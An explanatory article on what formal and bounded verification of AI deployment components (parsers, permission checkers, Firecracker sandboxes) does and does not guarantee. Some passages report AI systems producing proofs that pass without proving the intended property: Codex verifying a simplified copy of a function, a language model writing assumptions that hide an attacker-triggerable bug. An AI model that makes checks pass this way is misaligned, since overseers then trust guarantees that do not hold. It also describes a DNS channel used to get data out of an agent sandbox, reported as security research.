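# Formal and bounded verification of AI deployment components: what the proofs guarantee and where they stop

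## Pipeline components, proofs and the verified scope

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for most of its history it took so much expert labour that few programs were verified. The proofs behind CompCert, a C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the team behind Dafny, a programming language built for verification. AI systems now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

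A deployed AI model depends on a good deal of ordinary software, much of which can also be formally verified. The deployment pipeline is the chain of programs that carries requests to the model and carries its outputs or actions back into the world. A component is any part of the pipeline that engineers can analyse separately, such as a parser or a sandbox. Proofs about components often hold only within limits, for instance on input size or on how many times a loop runs, and this is called bounded verification. A proof about a component is useful, but how useful depends on exactly what it covers, which one-line announcements usually leave out.

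### One request through an agent

Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, to add up the invoices in a shared folder and email the total to a colleague. The request arrives over the network as a string of bytes. A parser turns the bytes into fields the program can use, such as the sender, the conversation and the text. A tokenizer then cuts the text into the numbered fragments that the model works on.

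Next, an inference engine runs the neural network. It combines the numbers that represent the text with the network's weights, the (often billions of) numbers that training produced, to compute a probability for each possible next fragment. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The weights are the learned part of the pipeline. Nobody wrote them, and nobody can explain line by line why they produce the output they do. The engine is ordinary compiled code.

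Eventually the model's output contains a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here "read this folder". A second parser extracts the name and arguments, and a permission checker looks up whether this agent, acting for this user, may read that folder. If so, the tool's code opens the files inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment (often a small virtual machine) that isolates the code from the rest of the host computer even when something goes wrong. The contents of the invoices go back to the model as input, and the loop runs again for the email.

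The pipeline therefore has one learned component surrounded by ordinary code. Engineers can often specify what the ordinary code must never do. For example, the parser must not write outside its memory, and the permission checker must not allow what the policy forbids. Nobody has a comparable specification for the learned component, which would have to define a correct answer to an arbitrary request.

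### Tests and proofs

A test runs a component on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it covers only those inputs. A proof covers every input in its scope, including those nobody thought of.

The difference between testing and proof shows up with rare values. A parser might read a four-byte length field and reserve one byte more than that length in memory. If the field holds 4,294,967,295, the largest value that fits, the sum wraps round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The parser then reserves no memory and writes the message over adjacent data. Only one of roughly 4.3 billion possible values triggers the bug, so a million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it. An experienced tester would try the largest value on purpose, but other bugs depend on values that look unremarkable, and a proof has to cover those as well.

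*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes a proof as a "forall" claim and a test as an "exists" claim. A failed test produces a bug report that an engineer can read and rerun. A proof supports a far stronger claim, but an error in any of the underlying definitions can invalidate it. Keles is therefore fairly confident in claims that someone has found a bug in a system, and much less confident in claims that someone has formally verified one.

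Tests also run the real program on a real machine, which a proof usually only describes. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and inspects the proofs that accompany small programs loaded into it. Although Keel has its own proof of correctness, its developers also fuzzed it, running it alongside the checker of another system, BCF, on about 64 million generated inputs. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. In BCF's checker, the same campaign exposed five of the bugs on the developers' list, including two that no other method had found. Fuzzing Keel checked an assumption of its proof, that C code translated by a real compiler behaves as the formal description of C predicts, without adding anything to the mathematics of the proof.

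### Specifications and the tools that check them

A specification can state one narrow property ("never reads outside its own memory") or describe a component's whole behaviour. Writing one takes many decisions, which *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) illustrates with a queue that several threads share. Before a prover can start, someone must decide whether the property concerns memory safety or the order in which items come out, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations happen in a single indivisible step. The paper notes that a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result.

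The basic tool is the solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that no such values exist. To prove a property, one gives the solver a formula that describes a violation of that property. The property is proved if the solver shows that no values make the formula true.

Model checkers search the possible executions of a program, or of a simplified model of one, for a violation. They return any violating execution they find, which makes them good debugging tools. A bounded model checker encodes all executions up to a limit as one formula and passes it to a solver. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which the user need not guide the proof by hand, but the guarantee holds only within the bounds and under the assumptions about the environment.

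Deductive verifiers such as Dafny can handle loops of any length, but they often need the programmer to write annotations, like loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through the loop). A solver then completes the rest of the proof. Dafny's developers concede that writing these annotations requires knowledge of logic that most programmers never acquired.

Proof assistants are languages for writing a proof out in full, and the two most relevant here are Rocq and Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and the result doesn't depend on whether an expert, a student or a language model wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, saw writing such proofs as a good use for language models, since a hallucinated proof does no harm when the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

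### The verified scope

Kolyakov and colleagues illustrate a bounded proof with a function that adds one to a whole number. A harness, the small program that sets up the proof, creates a number *x* without fixing its value, assumes that *x* is below 100, calls the function, and asserts that the result equals *x* + 1. The tool then checks all hundred values at once. The proof is correct, but the assumption limits it to values up to 99. It doesn't cover the top of the 32-bit range, where the addition overflows, which counts as an error in the Rust version of the example.

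The general form of such a claim is

$$\forall \tau:\; E_{b,M}(\tau) \Rightarrow P(\tau)$$

where *τ* is an execution of the program, *E* picks out the executions that the bound *b* and the environment model *M* allow, and *P* is the property. In words: for every execution allowed by bound *b* and environment model *M*, property *P* holds. The solver receives the opposite, as Kolyakov and colleagues set out:

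$$\Phi_{b,M}(\tau) = E_{b,M}(\tau) \wedge \neg P(\tau)$$

An execution that makes this formula true is an allowed execution that breaks the property. If none exists, the claim holds.

A higher bound enlarges the set of executions that *E* picks out, which strengthens the claim but usually takes more computation. An environment model that is too strict shrinks the set and may exclude real defects. One that is too loose admits executions that could never happen, and the tool returns false alarms. If the set is empty, no execution can violate the claim, so it is true of any program and the proof is vacuous.

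Tolmach and Klaus relay an example from research on AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The input was a deliberately wrong step, which claimed that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The AI system declared *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies the first condition, so the false statement became provable.

The verified scope of a proof is everything we must specify to give its claim a definite meaning: the code version, the property, the permitted inputs, the bounds and the environment model.

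A verification claim has to specify the exact version of the code, because a proof about source code does not cover the compiler's work and a proof about one release does not carry over to the next. In the Anthropic project, Claude patched bugs found along the way, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported, so users of a library that needed a patch get the guarantee only if they run the patched code. A proof may also cover only part of the software it is associated with. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the library behind the Signal messenger. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs apply to a harness program for one-to-one sessions and messaging. They do not cover the rest of the library.

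Some proofs are about a rewritten version of the code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in the modelling language TLA+. This led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but object to treating such a run as evidence that the code is now correct. The Lean text is the AI's interpretation of the program, and it could omit an error path without any proof failing. In a benchmark they cite, frontier AI systems' formal models of real software scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on conformance to the code. This gap is serious, and people will be tempted to overlook it in agent software because the software changes fast and few teams will check a formal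 model by hand.

Permitted inputs are those the harness allows, like the numbers below 100. Bounds limit the size or length of what the proof considers, such as how often a loop repeats or how deeply a function calls itself. A parser proof might permit any message but cover only ten passes of the main loop, so it would not cover the eleventh field of a long message. Some bounds are easy to change in principle. The Anthropic proofs apply to inputs under 64 MB, and *Pre-QED* (2026) describes that limit as a parameter, so anyone who wants a larger one can regenerate the specification and repeat the proof.

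A proof about a component relies on an environment model, which is a simplified description of everything outside that component. It covers the operating system, the clock, the memory allocator and any function that the component calls but the proof does not examine. In an AI pipeline it also covers the neural network, which a permission checker's proof can treat simply as a source of tool calls. If the proof allows for every possible tool call, it needs no assumption about the network and holds even when the network makes mistakes or an attacker controls it. This is the main reason proofs about ordinary code can be useful around a component that nobody can specify. If the proof instead assumes that tool calls are well formed, or that paths never contain certain characters, a single output that breaks the assumption takes the system outside the verified scope.

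### What a proof takes on trust

Every proof also depends on software, hardware and definitions that it assumes to be correct, which together form its trusted computing base. For the Anthropic proofs, *Pre-QED* includes the Rocq checker, the OCaml compiler, the operating system and the hardware in this base. The proofs, typically around 600,000 lines of Rocq, need almost no human review because the checker verifies them, but it does not verify the trusted computing base.

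The part of a verification that must be trusted is usually much smaller than the proof. In the Signal work of Chaudhuri and colleagues, about 6.5 million lines of Lean rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description, a ratio of 250 to one. This gives a reviewer far less to check, but 26,000 lines is still the length of a thick book, and a mistake in them could leave every proof formally valid without establishing what was intended.

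The Ethereum Foundation published a list of assumptions underlying Lean proofs about SP1, a virtual machine. The list includes the software that translates SP1's rules and the official description of the RISC-V processor design into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms or hypotheses behind them.

People often forget the compiler when they list what a proof relies on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recalls that talks about GPUVerify often prompted the question of whether the GPU compiler can be trusted. GPUVerify proves that GPU programs are free of a class of timing errors, but the driver for whichever GPU is present compiles the program at run time, so the developer cannot easily predict what the compiler will do. One remedy, which both Anthropic and Google DeepMind used, is to prove properties of the compiled machine code, so that the proof no longer relies on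 the compiler. Keles welcomes this but notes that the proof then relies on a formal description of the processor and, for Linux programs, another of how Linux runs a process, and that both descriptions need to be checked.

### "The parser is verified"

Take the short sentence in that heading and suppose that it refers to a parser from one of the libraries in the Anthropic project. With the conditions that EconoTimes and *Pre-QED* report, the claim becomes:

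The proof covers this exact build of the library and this one fuzz-test entry point, compiled to a statically linked, single-threaded RISC-V program. It guarantees that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The guarantee assumes that Linux behaves as modelled, that the program has the fixed amount of memory the model gives it, and that the processor description, the Rocq checker, the OCaml compiler, the operating system and the hardware are sound.

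This claim does not cover the same parser running in a multi-threaded service on Intel machines, which differs from the verified setup in at least two ways. A company that runs it that way may still have good reason to judge its parser safer than before, but the proof does not establish that. The property is also narrower than the word "verified" suggests, since a program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy it. *Pre-QED* notes that many fuzz tests include stronger checks, such as whether data survives being compressed and decompressed. A proof that such a test never fails covers those checks too.

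Other people use the same short sentence for a different property. Porto and de Melo, in *Foundations for Formally Verified Network Protocol Parsers in Lean 4*, wrote a parser for MQTT, a messaging protocol common in connected devices, and proved two facts relating it to a serializer, which turns packets into bytes. Parsing a serialized packet gives back the original packet, and any bytes the parser accepts are exactly what the serializer would produce from the parsed result. This is much closer to what most people mean by a correct parser. But if the serializer implements the MQTT standard incorrectly, the parser can contain the same error and both proofs will still hold.

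Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead speak of verifying certain properties of a certain program, with a list of what is trusted, proved and unproved. He is right about the list, at least where someone has to decide whether an AI system may go into use. The reasons for that decision are set out in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in such a case, alongside others such as expert judgement, and recommends that reviewers examine the soundness of the proofs, the quality of the tools and the match between the verified model and the system as built.

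## Firecracker: checking a sandbox component up to a bound

AI agents often run code inside virtual machines created by Firecracker, an open-source virtual machine monitor that Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote in Rust. A virtual machine monitor starts virtual machines and imitates the devices they expect, such as disks and network cards. According to the Firecracker project's site, its small virtual machines, or microVMs, start in under an eighth of a second and have only five imitated devices. Each microVM has its own operating-system kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past Firecracker and the host machine's kernel to reach anything else.

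Several current agent services depend on this barrier. In June 2026 AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs to run code written by users or by AI. Firecracker already handles over 15 trillion runs of ordinary Lambda functions a month, according to AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*. Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's managed service for hosting agents, uses the same barrier, according to theburningmonk (2026) in *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs*. Vercel's agent sandbox and the sandbox company E2B also use Firecracker, according to manveerc (2026) in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*. In *The box an agent runs in*, Adwankar inspected a cloud session of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code from the inside and found that it ran in a Firecracker microVM and reached the model over the network. In November 2026 AWS added Nitro Sandboxes, which run each opted-in container or other workload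 in its own Firecracker microVM, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026).

AWS engineers have used Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, to prove properties of two parts of Firecracker. One limits how much data a microVM can move, and the other passes requests between the microVM and the host.

### Unrolling a loop into a formula

A small program shows how a bounded model checker works. It adds up the lengths of *n* messages, each at most 65,535 bytes long, in an unsigned 32-bit counter:

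```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + length[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The counter can hold values up to 2^32 − 1, or 4,294,967,295. The property to prove is that the addition never overflows.

Kani translates Rust programs into a form that CBMC, an older checker for C, can analyse. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, set out what CBMC does next. It first removes the loop. Given a bound of 4, it writes out the loop body four times and puts each copy under a condition, so that the copy counts only if the program gets that far. It then gives every assignment its own variable, so *total* becomes *t*₀, *t*₁ and so on up to *t*₄. The result is a set of equations, *E*, that describes every execution with at most four messages. CBMC adds the negated property, which states that at least one addition overflows, and passes the whole formula to a solver:

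$$\underbrace{t_0 = 0 \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{4}\left(n \ge i \Rightarrow t_i = t_{i-1} + \ell_i\right)}_{E} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{\bigvee_{i=1}^{4}\left(n \ge i \wedge t_{i-1} + \ell_i > 2^{32}-1\right)}_{\neg P}$$

Here ℓ₁ to ℓ₄ are the message lengths, which can take any value from 0 to 65,535.

Any solution is a counterexample, in this case a number of messages and a set of lengths that make the counter overflow. Kani can turn the counterexample into a unit test for an engineer to run. If there is no solution, the property holds up to the bound. Sometimes the solver runs out of time or memory, and the result is inconclusive.

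### What happens after the fourth message

Four messages add up to at most 262,140 bytes, so the solver finds no overflow. But nothing in the program limits *n* to 4. It takes 65,537 messages of the maximum length to fill the counter exactly, since 65,537 × 65,535 = 2^32 − 1. The next message overflows it, even if that message contains only one byte.

To catch this kind of gap, the checker places an unwinding assertion, which states that the loop has finished, after the last copy of the loop body. In this example the solver can violate the assertion by choosing *n* = 5, so the checker reports a failure, which means that four copies did not cover the whole program. If the engineer switches the assertion off, the checker ignores every execution that needs a fifth pass and reports success even though the program can overflow.

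A bound of 65,538 would expose the overflow in principle, but the formula would then contain 65,538 copies of the loop body.

The engineer could instead write an assumption into the harness that *n* is at most 4. This rules out 5, so the unwinding assertion passes and the result covers every permitted input. The function is unchanged, though, and will still overflow if another part of the program calls it with 70,000 long messages. Someone now has to make sure that the calling code rejects a fifth message, which matters in an agent's pipeline because an attacker may well control how many messages arrive.

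A loop invariant makes the copies unnecessary. The invariant here is

$$\text{total} \le 65{,}535 \times i$$

where *i* is the number of messages added so far. It holds at the start, when both sides are zero. If it holds before some pass through the loop, that pass adds at most 65,535, so it holds afterwards with *i* + 1 in place of *i*. This is an ordinary proof by induction, and the checker has to examine only the start and one arbitrary pass, however many messages there are.

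The proof still needs a limit on *n*, but the invariant shows what that limit is. After a pass the total is at most 65,535 × (*i* + 1), which fits in the counter as long as *i* + 1 is at most 65,537. The engineer can relax the assumption from 4 messages to 65,537 without the proof needing more computation. Without any limit, the inductive step fails, and the solver returns a state in which the counter is full and one more message is waiting.

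### The rate limiter

Many customers' microVMs share one physical machine, and Firecracker's rate limiter uses a token bucket to stop any of them from taking more than its share of the disk or network. Each microVM has a bucket of tokens that refills at a fixed rate. The microVM uses one token for every byte it reads or writes, and has to wait when the bucket is empty. If the limit is 1 GB per second, no more than 1 GB should pass in any one-second interval.

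Kani (2023), a post on the checker's project blog, explains how the engineers turned this into something they could prove. The simplest harness creates a bucket with arbitrary contents, runs the function that adds new tokens, and asserts that the bucket is still valid, for instance that the budget does not exceed the bucket's size. The main property concerns the number of tokens added. If Δ is the time since the last update, *k* the number of new tokens and *r* the time it takes to earn one token, then

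$$0 \le \Delta - k \cdot r < r$$

The left-hand inequality means that the microVM never receives a token it has not earned, and the right-hand one means that it receives every whole token it has earned.

Kani cannot analyse a call to the system clock, because the operating system supplies the time. The engineers replaced that call with a stub, a stand-in function that returns any time no earlier than the previous one. The proof therefore covers every possible timing, including ones that no tester could produce on purpose. It also assumes that the real clock never runs backwards. Kani does not check this assumption because, as Delmas and colleagues point out, it does not compare a stub with the function it replaces.

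An earlier version of the rate limiter discarded fractions of a token. When the engineers changed it to carry the fractions forward, they also wrote a proof by hand that the new bookkeeping was correct. They expected the Kani proof to succeed too, but Kani reported that the property failed. The engineers had confused rounding up with rounding down in the handwritten proof.

In the Kani post's example of the error, a bucket holds 2 tokens and takes 3 nanoseconds to refill, so each token takes 1.5 nanoseconds. After 11 nanoseconds the microVM has earned 7 whole tokens, which took 10.5 nanoseconds. The code worked in whole nanoseconds and recorded only 10 as spent, so the microVM could use the unrecorded half-nanosecond again. Rounding up to 11 fixes this, but the microVM then loses half a nanosecond.

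A microVM with perfect timing could have exceeded its limit by up to 0.01% in some configurations. With a limit of 1 GB per second, the excess would have been about 1 KB per second. This was still the most serious of the five bugs that Kani found in the rate limiter. It would not have caused data loss, but ordinary testing was unlikely to find it because it depends on the exact nanosecond at which the function runs.

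Delmas and colleagues report a more direct comparison with fuzzing, from AWS's implementation of the network protocol QUIC. A fuzzer ran one function 16,777,216 times over more than ten minutes without a failure, while Kani found a failing case in 20 seconds. The bug occurred near the point where a length field grows from one byte to two, which random inputs rarely hit.

Firecracker's developers run the Kani proofs automatically on every code change. This keeps the proofs up to date with the code, but it also means a proof that takes hours is of little use to the project. In 2023 they had 27 harnesses, which took about 15 minutes to run. Delmas and colleagues count 34, which take 21 minutes.

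### The queue shared with the guest

The guest is the software inside a microVM. To read from its disk, the guest places a request in a queue in memory it shares with Firecracker, and Firecracker puts the response in the same memory. The queue's format follows the VirtIO standard. The guest can write anything into this memory, and Firecracker's threat model treats a guest as hostile from the moment it starts.

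The harness for the queue fills the guest's memory with arbitrary bytes, so the proof covers anything a hostile guest might have put there. The property it checks comes from the VirtIO standard's section on notifications. A guest can ask Firecracker to hold off notifying it until a particular request has been answered, which spares the guest some interruptions. The harness asserts that Firecracker does notify the guest when it reaches that request. The standard also recommends against sending unnecessary notifications, but the harness does not check this.

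Other parts of the harness are much less general. It places the three parts of the queue at fixed addresses, because arbitrary addresses would have made the formula too large, and assumes that this layout is valid. It also gives the guest a single region of memory, as Firecracker does for guests under 2 GB. The proof does not cover the largest guests, which have two regions.

The engineers also wrote harnesses that check only that the code never panics (Rust's term for a program stopping itself on an error). One of these exposed a bug in the code that validates the layout of a queue. A guest could place part of its queue in a range of addresses reserved for devices and crash Firecracker during start-up. Each Firecracker process runs only one microVM, according to the design document quoted by Kani (2022), so the guest would have crashed only its own machine.

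AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a more dangerous queue-handling bug, which became public in April 2026. The bug was in the code that connects VirtIO devices over PCI, an optional alternative to Firecracker's default method. A guest user with full privileges could change the queue's settings after the device had started and make Firecracker write outside its proper memory. This could crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, let the guest run code on the host. Anthropic reported the bug, and AWS said it did not affect any of AWS's own services.

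The 2023 queue harness could not have found this bug because it starts with a valid layout that never changes. Kani does check by default for out-of-bounds writes and division by zero, the two categories under which the US standards institute NIST lists the flaw. A harness that let the guest change the settings at the wrong moment would have had a good chance of catching it.

### Function contracts and results without a bound

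Loop bounds hardly restrict the two main Firecracker proofs, because the function that adds tokens has no long loop and the queue harness needs only one pass of a search through a single memory region. The clock stub and the fixed queue layout are the restrictions that matter.

Another function in the rate limiter is harder to check. It uses Euclid's algorithm to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so that the program can simplify the ratio of tokens to time. For 64-bit numbers the loop runs at most 93 times, so a bound of 94 covers every input. But when Delmas and colleagues tried that bound, Kani had not finished after an hour. After they added a loop invariant stating that each pass preserves the common divisors of the two numbers, Kani completed all 202 checks in 0.54 seconds.

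This proof guarantees the rest of the program only that the result is positive. A function that always returned 1 would also satisfy this postcondition. The researchers wanted to show that the result divides both inputs, but the solver could not derive this from the invariant.

That postcondition is part of a function contract. A contract consists of a precondition that callers must meet, a postcondition that the function guarantees, and a list of the memory that the function may change. The checker first proves that the function satisfies its contract. Then, at each call, it verifies the precondition and uses the postcondition in place of the function's code. If "*n* is at most 4" were a precondition of the message counter, the checker would test it at every call it analysed, so nobody would have to remember it.

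Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, added contracts to ESBMC, another checker for C, and measured the effect on checking time. Without contracts, if a function's loop needs *N* copies and the program calls the function *K* times, the formula contains *N* × *K* copies. With contracts, the checker unrolls the loop *N* times in a single check of the function, and each call then adds little work. For a loop bound of 10 and ten calls, contracts cut the time from 42.0 seconds to 1.8. For a bound of 20 and ten calls, checking took 12.5 seconds with contracts and exceeded the 120-second limit without them. With a single call, contracts made checking the same example two to five times slower.

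Wang and colleagues also state that a bounded result becomes unconditional if all the unwinding assertions pass, because no execution then runs past the bound. If any assertion fails, the guarantee covers only executions up to the bound. Unconditional results are common for code whose loops have a fixed length. For example, ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers, works on lists of exactly 256 numbers. At that size, neither ESBMC nor CBMC finished within ten minutes by unrolling everything, but both finished with contracts.

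"Unconditional" here refers only to the length of loops. The ML-KEM proof shows that the numbers end up in the required range, which is a small part of what makes encryption secure. The researchers also replaced some constant-time helper functions with simpler code that gives the same results. An unconditional proof also still depends on any preconditions. For example, a message counter with a limit of 4 and a passing unwinding assertion has an unconditional proof in this sense, but it still overflows if a caller ignores the limit.

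Wang and colleagues argue that replacing a function with its contract hides no violation that full unrolling would find at the same bound, although a vague contract can cause false alarms. They checked the core of this argument in Lean. The Lean model leaves out loops, C's memory and ESBMC's own code, so they also planted faults in a program. The method with contracts caught every fault that full unrolling caught.

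The researchers' own experiments included checks that could not detect a violation. In six benchmark programs, violating the property called a function that aborted the program. A bounded checker treats an abort as the end of that execution, not as an error, so all six programs passed. They passed again when the researchers replaced each property with its opposite. After the researchers corrected this, contracts made four of the six between 3.2 and 11 times faster. Testing the opposite property takes little effort, and anyone who relies on a bounded proof should ask whether somebody has tried it.

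### Outside the proofs

The Kani proofs cover selected functions in a code base that Kolyakov and colleagues measure at about 114,000 lines. They also assume that only one thread runs at a time. Firecracker runs several threads, and a guest can rewrite shared memory between two reads by Firecracker. In the queue harness, that memory can contain anything, but the guest cannot change it while the function runs. Kani analyses an intermediate form of the Rust program, so the correctness of the machine code also depends on the rest of the compiler.

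Firecracker relies on the host's Linux kernel, in particular a part called KVM, to keep the microVMs apart. The Kani proofs don't cover that code. If a guest escapes, a companion program called the jailer is supposed to confine it. In January 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer that allowed an attacker to overwrite files on the host.

Firecracker's isolation also assumes that the processor does not leak data between programs, and a proof about a token bucket does not cover this assumption. Programs that share a processor can sometimes recover each other's secrets from traces left in caches and other shared parts. Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues found in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* that Firecracker itself gives little protection against such attacks, so the host's operator has to rely on defences in the hardware and the kernel.

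A microVM with perfect isolation can still have the wrong permissions. LogRocket's *Comparing AI agent sandbox platforms* describes how researchers at the security company BeyondTrust got data out of AgentCore without breaking Firecracker's isolation. AgentCore's sandbox mode was supposed to block all outside access, but it still allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The researchers used these queries as a hidden channel for commands. The sandbox's access rights were also too broad, which let the researchers read stored personal data and credentials. AWS first said the behaviour was intended, then closed the DNS channel in April 2026.

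## What 2,005 bounded proofs in open-source projects cover

In November 2026, Kolyakov and colleagues examined the 2,005 bounded proofs in 24 open-source projects, including Firecracker, encryption libraries, operating-system kernels and a database. Twelve of the projects use CBMC on C code and twelve use Kani on Rust.

The researchers searched public code for traces of the two tools and found 1,602 repositories. Removing copies, tutorials and benchmarks left 457. From these they picked 12 for each tool, favouring popular, mature projects from different fields. The sample therefore represents well-run projects better than typical ones. Several of the 24 come from AWS, so the sample may partly reflect one company's habits.

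They then reran each proof in its own container, using the project's own settings, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. 1,896 proofs finished, and another 52 finished with higher limits. None of them found a violation of the property they check, though two reported that a loop bound was too small. This is to be expected of proofs that developers maintain.

### Inside a typical harness

The median harness has seven lines of code, and the median proof takes 0.62 seconds. The two groups of developers work rather differently:

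| | CBMC (C) | Kani (Rust) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 1,320 | 685 |
| Make assumptions about inputs | 78.7% | 32.7% |
| Replace functions with models | 44.8% | 5.0% |
| Set a loop bound | 68.9% | 25.3% |
| Finished, some with the larger budget | 98.9% | 93.9% |

Of the proofs, 63% make at least one explicit assumption about the inputs, and 54% set a loop bound. Among those that set one, the median for the largest bound is two, although one proof sets a bound of 1,515. All 24 projects use unwinding assertions in at least some harnesses, so where a bound of two is enough, the input assumptions may be the real restriction, as they were for the message counter. Only three projects contain any loop invariants.

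Function models are stand-ins like Firecracker's clock stub. About half of them are contracts that the developers verified separately. Developers rarely check the stand-ins themselves, but one Firecracker harness confirms that the clock stub never goes backwards.

Most projects add properties of their own to the tools' built-in checks. For example, the proofs for the encryption library mlkem-native show that if encryption fails, the output buffer is either unchanged or filled with zeros. Developers largely accept the default settings for the built-in checks. The C projects enable 97% of CBMC's default checks but only 53% of its optional ones, and the Rust projects enable none of Kani's optional checks. Only two of the 12 C projects check for memory leaks, so the proofs in the other ten can pass even if the program slowly uses up its memory.

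### Coverage of the proof and coverage of the project

The median proof covers 98% of the lines that its harness can reach through function calls. Code the harness can't reach is not counted. If a harness checks one 20-line function that calls nothing else, and the proof reaches all 20 lines, its coverage is 100% whether the project has 50 functions or 10,000.

Kolyakov and colleagues counted the functions in each project in which a proof reaches at least one line. The projects have 35 to 12,570 functions each, and the proofs cover 1 to 264 of them, so coverage in the largest project cannot exceed about 2%. Small libraries often come close to full coverage, but the share falls steeply with project size (the rank correlation is −0.85, where −1 would mean that every larger project had lower coverage).

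Low coverage of a project can still be a sensible choice if the proofs cover the riskiest code. In the kernel of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, 65% of the proofs concern a single module. The researchers could not tell whether developers choose such targets deliberately or run out of time. For a component of a deployment pipeline, whether the proofs cover the functions that handle untrusted input matters more than either percentage.

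A covered line is also just a line that some permitted execution reaches. The harness may not check what the line computes.

### Proofs that cannot fail

The researchers found mistakes in the specifications of 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of these harnesses still verified successfully. A language model, GPT-6.1-sol, flagged suspicious cases and one of the researchers reviewed them, so the model may have missed other mistakes.

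One mistake is in the contract for an mlkem-native function that copies new data into a buffer if a flag is zero and should otherwise leave the buffer unchanged. The contract is meant to check the second case by comparing the buffer with its contents from before the function ran, but it saves only the buffer's address. The tool therefore reads the new contents at that address and compares each value with itself. This check would pass even if the function overwrote the buffer with arbitrary data when the flag was not zero.

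Another mistake is in x86_64, a Rust library for working directly with processor hardware. Its harness is meant to separate addresses that should make the function panic from ordinary ones. The condition it uses is "the address is not *A*, or it is not *B*", where *A* and *B* are different. Every address satisfies this, because no address can equal both. The proof for ordinary addresses keeps only those that fail the condition, so the tool reports success without checking any inputs.

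An assertion in the encryption library s2n-tls compares a two-byte number with the expected value but is missing a pair of brackets. Because of C's operator precedence, the assertion passes whenever the upper byte is not zero.

These three kinds of mistake affect 21 harnesses in four projects. All 21 verified successfully, so the verdict does not distinguish them from sound proofs.

The address proof is vacuous because the bad assumption leaves no executions to check. The buffer example has many executions, but when the flag is not zero, a violation would require a value to differ from itself, so the solver can never find one.

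Tools that detect vacuity can miss this second problem. A common method replaces part of the specification with "false" and checks whether the result changes. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) points out that a comparison between two values from the same faulty component passes this test, since replacing either value with "false" changes the result. The comparison is still useless because a fault in the component changes both values together.

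### Harnesses written by AI

Only 5.2% of the 2,005 proofs show signs of AI assistance, so these are mostly human mistakes. An AI system might avoid leaving out a bracket, but it can also make a proof pass by assuming too much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives the example of a driver setting that normally lies between 0 and 16. A language model might reasonably write that range into the harness, but an attacker can trigger the bug by supplying a negative number. The analyser would correctly report that the harness contains no error, because the harness excludes negative numbers.

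*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by giving the language model only small parts of the job. An ordinary program directs the work. It starts with a harness that allows almost any input, sets every loop bound to 1, and replaces functions outside the chosen source files with stand-ins that can return anything. It then raises the bounds of loops that affect memory accesses or keep CBMC from reaching them. With so few restrictions, CBMC reports many violations that could never happen in the real program. For each violation, the model proposes an assumption that would exclude it, then checks whether the function's callers guarantee that assumption. If they do, the assumption goes into the harness. If a caller can break it and trigger the error, AutoSOUP reports a bug.

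AutoSOUP exposed 40 of 60 known vulnerabilities that researchers had put back into three embedded operating systems by reversing the fixes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which received the goal and the success criteria but no method, exposed 17. Codex missed 17 because the proofs ran out of time or memory and 14 because its environment models were inaccurate. Inaccurate environment models caused only two of AutoSOUP's misses. Codex also often failed to compile the real function and verified a simplified copy instead. These experiments used GPT-5.3-Codex, and newer models may well do better. AutoSOUP took about two hours and $3 per harness, compared with ten minutes and 80 cents for Codex alone. It also uncovered 20 new vulnerabilities that an outsider could trigger.

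The weak point is the step that adds assumptions. CBMC verified an average of 413 out of 580 memory-safety checks per component before this step and 532 out of 539 after it. Much of the apparent safety therefore depends on the model's assumptions about what callers guarantee, and a wrong assumption could hide a real bug.

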